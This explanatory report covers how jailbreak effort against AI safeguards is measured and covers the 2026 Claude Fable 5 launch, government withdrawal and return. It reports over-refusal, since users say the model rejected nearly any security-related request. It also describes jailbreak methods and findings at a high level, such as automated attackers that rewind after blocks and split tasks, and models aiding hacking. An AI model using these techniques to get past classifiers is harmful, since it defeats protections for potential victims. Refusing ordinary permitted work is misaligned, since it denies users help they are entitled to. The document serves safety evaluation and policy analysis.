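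Xander Davies, who works on these attacks at UK AISI, gave more comparisons in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). The figures are approximate, and he describes time as a "pretty rough metric".

| What varied | Easier case | Harder case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider, for recent models | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Type of harm, for one model | 10 minutes for other harmful requests | 5 hours for biological misuse |
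| Access | Open weights, about 15 times easier | Closed models |

Anyone who can download a model's weights can, with little effort, remove its trained refusals and switch off any classifier around it. The developer cannot fix copies that other people hold. For closed models, AISI attributes the differences in how hard safeguards are to break mostly to how much work a company puts into its defences and where it chooses to use them.

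A lab can therefore publish a high figure for the effort needed to break a model's biological weapons safeguards, even if the same model's safeguards on another subject fail in minutes. AISI also cautions that a model's compliance with a harmful request may not indicate risk, since the answers could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was released in April 2026. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had identified for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

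Six hours is slightly less than the seven AISI had needed for the better-defended model in its December report, but defences may still have been improving. Safeguards against hacking had usually been much easier to break than those against biological misuse, and the attackers had gained experience.

### What a number of hours means

If a team attacks a system for 40 hours without breaking it, the test shows only that this team's first break would have taken more than 40 hours. The average for such teams could still be shorter, because this one may have been unlucky. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, the rule of three allows an average as low as 40 ÷ 3, or about 13 hours.

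Participants in Anthropic's bug bounty spent 3,242 hours, by the low estimate, without finding a universal jailbreak. By the same rule, that result is compatible with an average as low as about 1,080 hours per jailbreak. At that rate, a thousand attackers of the same skill working at once would need about an hour to find one.

Numbers matter this much because only one attacker has to succeed. Suppose that one team needs 40 hours on average, again with a constant chance per hour. The probability that it has found nothing after t hours is e^(−t/40). For 100 independent teams, the probability that none of them has found anything is

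(e^(−t/40))^100 = e^(−t/0.4)

The defender therefore has an average of 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes, before the first break, and there is a 92% chance that at least one team succeeds within the first hour. The teams still do an average of 40 hours of work between them before that break.

Real attackers are slower at the start, because each team has to learn how the system behaves. If every team needs five hours of preparation and then another 35 on average to break the system, the first break among 100 teams will take about 5 hours and 21 minutes. Teams that try the same ideas also shorten that time less than independent teams would. But if a few teams are much better than the rest, the first break will probably come sooner than you would expect from the average team's time.

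All four successes in Anthropic's seven-day demonstration came in the last two days, so the first five days were a poor guide to what followed. This pattern looks more like learning than a constant chance of success. If successes had been equally likely on each day, the probability that all four would fall in the last two would have been (2/7)^4, or about 0.7%. Participants had to work through eight levels, and Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day, so the late successes have several possible explanations.

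Red-teaming also cannot establish the minimum effort needed to break a safeguard, even with more testers. A successful attack that took seven hours shows that the quickest possible attack takes at most seven hours, but failed attacks don't show that a quicker one is impossible. Claiming that every attack takes at least a week is therefore another worst-case claim.

### Sharing, learning and automation

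An attack that takes seven hours to invent may take minutes to copy. Once someone posts or sells a jailbreak, the time its inventor needed is a poor guide to how long the next user will need. The ten-minute figure for the older model in AISI's comparison is an example of this. For everyone but the inventor, how quickly the lab fixes the weakness matters more than how long it took to find.

Davies observes that whenever defenders have made progress, the AISI team has developed more sophisticated attacks, and expects this to continue. A model whose safeguards took experts seven hours to break in 2025 might now take the same experts much less time, even if the model hasn't changed.

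Automation can make old figures obsolete even faster. In February 2026, AISI announced a fully automated method that had produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and it believed this was the first automated attack to do so. The 3,700 hours in the 2025 demonstration are still a measure of how the defence held up against the participants, but not of how long someone with the new method would need. Any figure in hours should come with a date and a list of the testers' tools.

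Labs can also automate the search for jailbreaks. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It also used human experts, and when people report a jailbreak, it reproduces the attack, fixes the weakness and retests. Nobody has a reliable way to convert chip hours into hours of work by a human attacker. If the search method is poor, even a very long search can miss jailbreaks that a person would find quickly.

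### A safety case for misuse safeguards

To decide whether to release a model, a lab needs to know how many hours its safeguards take to break, how long attackers are willing to work, whether it will notice them and how quickly it can respond. A safety case can combine these in one argument. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the lab argues that the model isn't capable enough to give dangerous help. Once the model is capable enough, the lab needs a control case, which relies on safeguards.

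Researchers from Redwood Research, UK AISI and elsewhere worked out a control case for an imaginary lab. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, consider novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The lab proceeds in five steps:

1. Experts write a set of requests that represents the help such a person would need.
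2. A red team tries to get the requests answered, and the lab records how many each tester has completed after each hour of work.
3. The lab adds time for account bans. Testers keep their accounts, but whenever the lab would have banned one, it adds the time that a separate team needed to get a new account.
4. A mathematical model converts the extra time into an estimate of harm.
5. After release, the red team keeps attacking, and the lab repairs the safeguards or restricts access before the estimate passes a limit set in advance.

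The model in the fourth step multiplies the number of attempts a year, a, by the damage from a successful one, D, and by the average chance of success:

expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds. Safeguards delay p(t) without changing the information in the model, so a given chance of success takes longer to reach and more people give up first. The lab then subtracts the harm that would have occurred without the AI model.

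Suppose that 20 people a year make an attempt, and that anyone who gets all the necessary help has a 10% chance of success. Without safeguards, getting that help takes 30 days and half of the people persist that long, so one succeeds each year on average. If safeguards and bans add 90 days, and only 5% of people persist for 120 days, the average falls to one success every ten years, which prevents nine-tenths of the harm even though the safeguards can still be broken.

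Fast repair is meant to reduce the harm if someone publishes a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which the safeguards suddenly stop working for everyone. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the limit because novices still needed a long time to do the rest of the work, so a lab that responded within a month would be in time. If the lab can't repair the safeguards, it can restrict access, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it withdrew Claude Fable 5 on the government's orders.

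This also makes the 24-minute calculation less alarming. If the lab repairs each jailbreak within a day, a novice who needs help on 30 separate days has to keep finding or obtaining new ones. A quick first jailbreak may therefore not give anyone enough help to cause a disaster.

Successful attacks are hard to notice because they are often the ones that classifiers did not flag. Someone who buys a finished jailbreak may leave no trail, unlike someone who tries hundreds of prompts. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical lab pays for reported jailbreaks and even buys them on black markets, but this would help only with jailbreaks that someone is willing to sell to it.

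### Worst-case reasoning within limits

Nobody can show that a current language model will refuse every possible harmful prompt, so a rule that required such proof would prevent the release of any model with dangerous abilities. Clymer and colleagues apply worst-case reasoning to a smaller problem. They assume that the safeguards may fail completely and without warning, then ask whether the lab can respond before the harm becomes too great. The argument does not depend on which prompt causes the failure, so, unlike ordinary red-teaming, it covers jailbreaks that no tester has imagined. Clymer and colleagues also require testers to be more skilled than the novices they represent and every estimate to err towards overstating the risk. The conclusion covers even the worst jailbreak, provided the stated limits hold.

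AISI describes strong safeguards as a way to create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society can prepare before a dangerous ability becomes widely available. Its December report cites estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months. Safeguards that hold for that long on the most capable models could be worth having even if someone breaks them later.

The limits are largely guesses. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month response time arbitrary and their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They say some of its assumptions are false, though they believe a lab can make all of them cautious. Much of the evidence in their example is expert judgement about what attackers would do. A red team can measure how long a jailbreak takes, but not how many would-be attackers would persist that long. In the calculation above, if 20% of people rather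 than 5% would persist for 120 days, the expected number of successes would be four times as high.

Choosing pessimistic numbers helps only if someone knows roughly what the realistic ones are. Clymer and colleagues also worry that a lab that is too pessimistic will "cry wolf" and restrict its models unnecessarily. Their approach does at least state each guess explicitly, so a critic can change it and check whether the conclusion still holds, which is impossible when a lab reports only that testers spent 3,000 hours and found nothing.

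Some limits exclude attackers who matter. A case about novices with less than $30,000 does not cover a government or a well-funded criminal group. A case that relies on a one-month response also assumes that the harm takes much longer than a month to carry out. Clymer and colleagues leave faster harms as an open problem. Some cyberattacks take only hours or days, and the universal jailbreak that AISI developed for GPT-5.5 in six hours was for hacking.

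## Claude Fable 5, tested, withdrawn and restored, June 2026 onward

Hacking was also the main concern when Anthropic prepared to release Claude Fable 5. In April 2026, the company had restricted an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Less than three months later, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted, Anthropic offered a model of the same class to everyone. The company relied on new safeguards to make the release safe. Three days after the launch, the US government intervened because of a jailbreak.

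Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to vetted partners who defend important software. Fable 5 has additional safeguards against misuse for hacking and biology. When these safeguards flag a request, most Anthropic products pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model.

### The tests before launch

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models makes an unusually specific claim about the hacking safeguards. It is a bounded-attacker claim, in that Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts but did not expect them to be perfect. Like Anthropic's 2026 classifiers, the safeguards have two stages, a probe of the model's internal activations and a classifier that examines whatever the probe flags.

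For most of the tests, Anthropic used a set of hacking tasks, such as exploiting a software flaw or writing ransomware. It chose tasks that its older models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failed attack would be evidence of good safeguards rather than a lack of skill.

| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public bounty, run with Gray Swan | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, some 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks, no universal one |
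| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| UK AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then parts of longer attacks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | At least ten days | Several narrow jailbreaks, no universal one |
| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | No jailbreaks |
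| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | No tasks completed, but inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful single requests answered |

Most of the human effort therefore went into attacking Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5. The launch announcement, as ITPro quotes it, cited over 1,000 hours of bounty testing without a universal jailbreak, but the system card shows that those hours came from a public bounty that used Opus 4.8. Both models had the same classifier, but Anthropic had to train a separate probe for Opus 4.8 because the probe depends on a particular model's activations. The bounty was a reasonable way to test the classifier, but it provides little evidence of how well Fable 5's probe works.

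The contestants also lacked some tools that a real attacker would have. They could not connect their own programs to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. Anthropic lists both limits in the system card.

Its automated attacker, a version of Opus 4.7 without safety training, did not have the second limit. It could rewind after a block and divide a task into pieces. It completed 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, both with their usual safeguards, but only 5% against Fable 5. According to SC Media's *'Mythos-level' Fable model released to public*, Anthropic described the tasks as mostly simple and unrepresentative of real hacking, and said it had seen no successful jailbreaks on more complex ones. The remaining 5% may therefore be less dangerous than the figure suggests,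 but the test is also weaker evidence about serious attacks.

Trajectory Labs achieved a more serious result, finding a way to make Opus 4.8, with Fable 5's safeguards, exploit a flaw in Firefox. The company had developed the attack against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. It then spent about five more days on Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated method UK AISI had used to break Anthropic's earlier classifiers in February, but found no universal jailbreak.

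### Two results for the same kind of request

The unnamed partner and UK AISI both tested the final launch version of the safeguards with single requests for help with hacking. The partner used 30 public jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful requests. UK AISI developed its own jailbreak and got answers within a few hours. A lab that had only the partner's result could have concluded that Fable 5 never answers such requests. Nasr and colleagues had found the same gap between ready-made and adaptive attacks in 2025.

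After about two more days, UK AISI could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of an attack using software tools, but could not reliably get it to complete a long attack. The institute was still modifying its method when Anthropic released the model.

UK AISI warned readers not to treat these times as a measure of robustness, because the testing period was short and the team had to adapt its methods to long tasks. So neither the few hours nor the two days without a complete attack shows how strong the safeguards were. Anthropic had predicted that the safeguards would last several days against top experts, but the launch came before anyone knew whether the prediction was right. The experts who had made the most progress on Fable 5 itself had worked for less than three days when they reported.

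### What the private bounty can show

The private bounty gives the clearest result for Fable 5 itself. None of the 2,000 submissions succeeded. By the rule of three, similar participants could still succeed in up to 3 of every 2,000 submissions, or 0.15%.

The test was also too small to show whether Fable 5 was as hard to break as its stand-in. The public bounty produced two jailbreaks in about 100,000 attempts. If a submission is comparable to an attempt, 2,000 submissions would produce an average of 0.04 jailbreaks at that rate. If Fable 5 had been ten times easier to break, the average would have been 0.4, and the private bounty would still have had about a two-in-three chance of finding no jailbreaks.

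None of this sets an upper limit on what a determined attacker could achieve, since such an attacker learns from each block and concentrates on whatever nearly worked. The 0.15% figure covers only people who had passed Anthropic's verification checks and attacked the model for a short time through a contest website. UK AISI's team could use automated methods, and it found a partial jailbreak of the same safeguards within hours.

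### Launch and the first disputed jailbreaks

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. The same day, Xander Davies of UK AISI wrote on X that the team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

A well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator soon claimed to have "liberated" the model and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Pliny had got the model to keep responding after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not got past the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse.

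The security writer Bruce Schneier nevertheless wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that someone had bypassed the restriction. Whether he was right depends on which restriction is meant. Pliny's screenshots are some evidence that someone got round the model's trained refusals, which is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense. They are poor evidence that Fable 5 would help with a serious attack, which Anthropic had built the classifiers to prevent.

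Other users complained instead that the model refused too much. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, as saying that it rejected anything remotely related to security, even a request to read a blog post.

### The Amazon report and the export-control order

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's hacking safeguards while testing the model that week. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies called senior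 officials that evening and the next morning.

The two sides give different accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, and would not describe the threat.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived shortly after 5 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to the two models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first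 time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. The order's terms also covered UK AISI's red team, which was partway through testing the safeguards.

### The government's case

The government did not publish the order, so its reasons are known mostly from officials' remarks to the press. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote on X that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A senior official spoke to Fox Business of Anthropic's "recklessness" (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*), and officials said in the same article that the workaround opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. A White House official also said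 that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered's retelling of a Politico story.

The administration had other grievances. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, after Anthropic had given more organisations access to Mythos. Anthropic was also in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. CyberScoop quotes Senator Mark Warner questioning whether the order reflected objective security concerns. But Steptoe, a law firm, notes that Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, agreed with the administration.

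### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic answered the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the model identified a few minor, known software flaws, and had found that other public models could identify them without a jailbreak. The company objected to recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users over one narrow jailbreak, and argued that the same standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything.

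Anthropic gave more detail after the dispute ended, writing in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration.

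Anthropic had also shown Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris judged that the researchers had asked for routine defensive work, and that removing a model's ability to do it would make the model worse at repairing software.

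### Any bypass, or a broad and harmful one

According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted safeguards for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass. The claim that nobody can bypass a safeguard is a worst-case claim, and a single jailbreak of any kind refutes it. Anthropic had claimed only that successful jailbreaks would be either narrow or very expensive to find. A narrow jailbreak is not evidence against that claim, because Anthropic had predicted narrow jailbreaks and participants in its own bounty had already found two.

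Sacks described a more modest demand, that the developer fix this particular jailbreak or withdraw the model. A lab can meet that demand, but as a general rule it would let anyone who found a harmless bypass take a product off the market until the developer fixed it.

The same disagreement could arise at a pharmacy chain that sets its chatbot to block every question about medicines, including harmless ones, to be sure of catching requests for doses. Suppose a tester gets the chatbot to explain what aspirin is. The chatbot has answered a question it was meant to block, but it has not given anyone a dose. In the earlier notation, the two sides would disagree about c, the most harm they are willing to accept, and so about whether the reply counts as a failure.

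Anthropic had designed Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. According to the company, the Amazon technique got the model to answer requests within that margin but did not unlock the dangerous abilities the classifiers protect.

The sides also disagreed about facts, which a different standard would not have settled. If the workaround had opened up the full abilities of Mythos 5, as officials told Fox Business, it would have been a serious failure by Anthropic's standard too. The public evidence favours Anthropic. The comparison with other models is specific and repeatable, and Moussouris is an outside expert, but Anthropic ran the comparison and chose whom to show the paper. The National Security Agency may have confirmed that the technique worked, but that would not show that the technique gave an attacker anything new.

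The government's best argument was that, three days after launch, nobody could be sure a narrow jailbreak would stay narrow, and UK AISI had just announced progress towards a universal one. A short pause to find out would have been defensible. The 90-minute deadline is harder to justify, as is the government's failure to tell Anthropic in its letter what the problem was.

### The new classifier and the return

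Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report, and said it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The company also said that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

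The 99% figure applies to one known technique and doesn't predict how well the classifiers would handle new attacks. The repair also made them flag more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Moussouris later complained that "trigger-happy guardrails" hinder defenders and leave the flaws in their software for attackers to find.

In the same post, Anthropic repeated that it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Officials let Fable 5 return without a worst-case guarantee, whatever they had asked for on 12 June. They accepted a fix for one jailbreak technique and promises that included earlier government access to new models and their safeguards, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks.

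Anthropic also wrote on 30 June that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The model had launched about three weeks earlier, but the public had been able to use it for less than four days, so this was weaker evidence than the launch date would suggest.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

With no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was, Anthropic and the government could each call the same finding trivial or alarming. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, on which it was working with partners that included Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informative, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

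| Axis | What raises the score |
| --- | --- |
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | The same technique works on more targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into a working attack takes less effort and skill |
| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain the technique more easily, with full marks if it is public |

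The sum of the four scores determines a provisional level. Assessors may raise that level, for example if the developer has no quick fix, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would have scored high, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would get CJS-0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw. Anthropic says other models could do everything Fable 5 did in the Amazon report, so the jailbreak in that report would presumably get CJS-0 as well.

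This is a sensible way to decide which repairs are urgent. It also gives officials and developers a more precise question to debate than whether a jailbreak exists, since anyone with access to the other models can test a claim about capability gain. The draft also lists in detail what the classifiers should and should not block, which gives testers the definite standard that Cattell had found missing from most models' documentation.

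However, the scale measures only the danger a jailbreak adds to what is already available. If several labs release models with similar abilities and equally weak safeguards, each lab can rate its own jailbreaks low because attackers could use a competitor's model instead, even though an attack would harm its victims just as much.

The scale also applies only to jailbreaks that somebody has found. Ten reports at CJS-1 do not rule out that somebody will find a CJS-4, particularly if the people most able to find one have no good way to report it.

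### Reporting jailbreaks after release

In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave argued in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that outsiders often have no way to report jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several labs before release. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

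In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's main complaint about OpenAI and Anthropic is secrecy. To join either company's bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks, a researcher has to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from revealing even jailbreaks it has already fixed without the company's consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a working jailbreak too early could help a terrorist. But computer-security researchers have long handled this problem by keeping a flaw secret for a few months while the developer repairs it and then publishing it, whereas an indefinite ban continues to protect the lab's reputation after it has stopped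 protecting the public.

A jailbreak often works on several companies' models, as the 2025 agent contest showed. When a researcher reports one to the first company, the agreements do not clearly allow the researcher to warn the others.

Critics also object that the labs grade the reports themselves, usually by criteria that outsiders cannot see. A lab that wants to announce that its model survived red-teaming has a reason to decide that a jailbreak was not universal. For example, Anthropic was probably right to classify the Amazon technique as minor, but it stood to lose a great deal if it was wrong, and nobody has published the report for others to check.

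Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise one exception, which Anthropic created after the government's intervention. Anyone can report a hacking jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay, and it excludes jailbreaks involving biological or chemical weapons, which are still subject to secrecy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened the hacking channel because it was under pressure, not because hacking is the more serious risk. Anthropic may instead have excluded weapons jailbreaks because publishing their details is more dangerous, but that would not justify silence about jailbreaks it has fixed.

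Barton-Cooper and Gleave want labs to publish their grading criteria, accept reports all year round and limit how long researchers must stay silent. In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive and grade reports, warn every affected lab and release statistics on how long fixes take. Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. The clearinghouse would need labs to cooperate, and some may prefer not to. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a written record of known risks could help people sue a lab later.

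Their criticism weakens any claim that relies on a lack of reported failures. When a lab says it knows of no universal jailbreak, readers need to know who could have reported one and who would have been free to say so if the lab disagreed.

### Later models

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, the next version, reports results similar to those for Fable 5. The automated attacker completed 4.5% of its tasks, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 on the same test. Trajectory Labs tested the new model for 74 hours with more than 6,500 requests and found neither a complete working attack nor a universal jailbreak. 10a Labs sent about 6,700 prompts, also without success. Anthropic reported more outside testing of the released model itself than it had for Fable 5, so it relied less on a stand-in.

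Anthropic also said it had found no "critical" jailbreak, meaning one that was serious on all four axes of its new scale. A jailbreak that gave an attacker powerful and broad help but that only a specialist could find would not count as critical, so the statement is weaker than it may appear. UK AISI has such specialists and had made more progress against Fable 5 than any other outside tester. However, it did not test Mythos 5.1, the model underneath Fable 5.1, before release.

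OpenAI's models give less reason for confidence about resistance to universal jailbreaks. The company had run a very long automated search for them in GPT-5.6, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that a universal jailbreak still got GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship version, to help with cyberattacks. The 91.5% refusal rate that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra is not directly comparable with the 4.5% for Fable 5.1, because the two companies used different tasks and attackers, and OpenAI's figure covers the model's refusals while Anthropic's covers the model and its classifiers.
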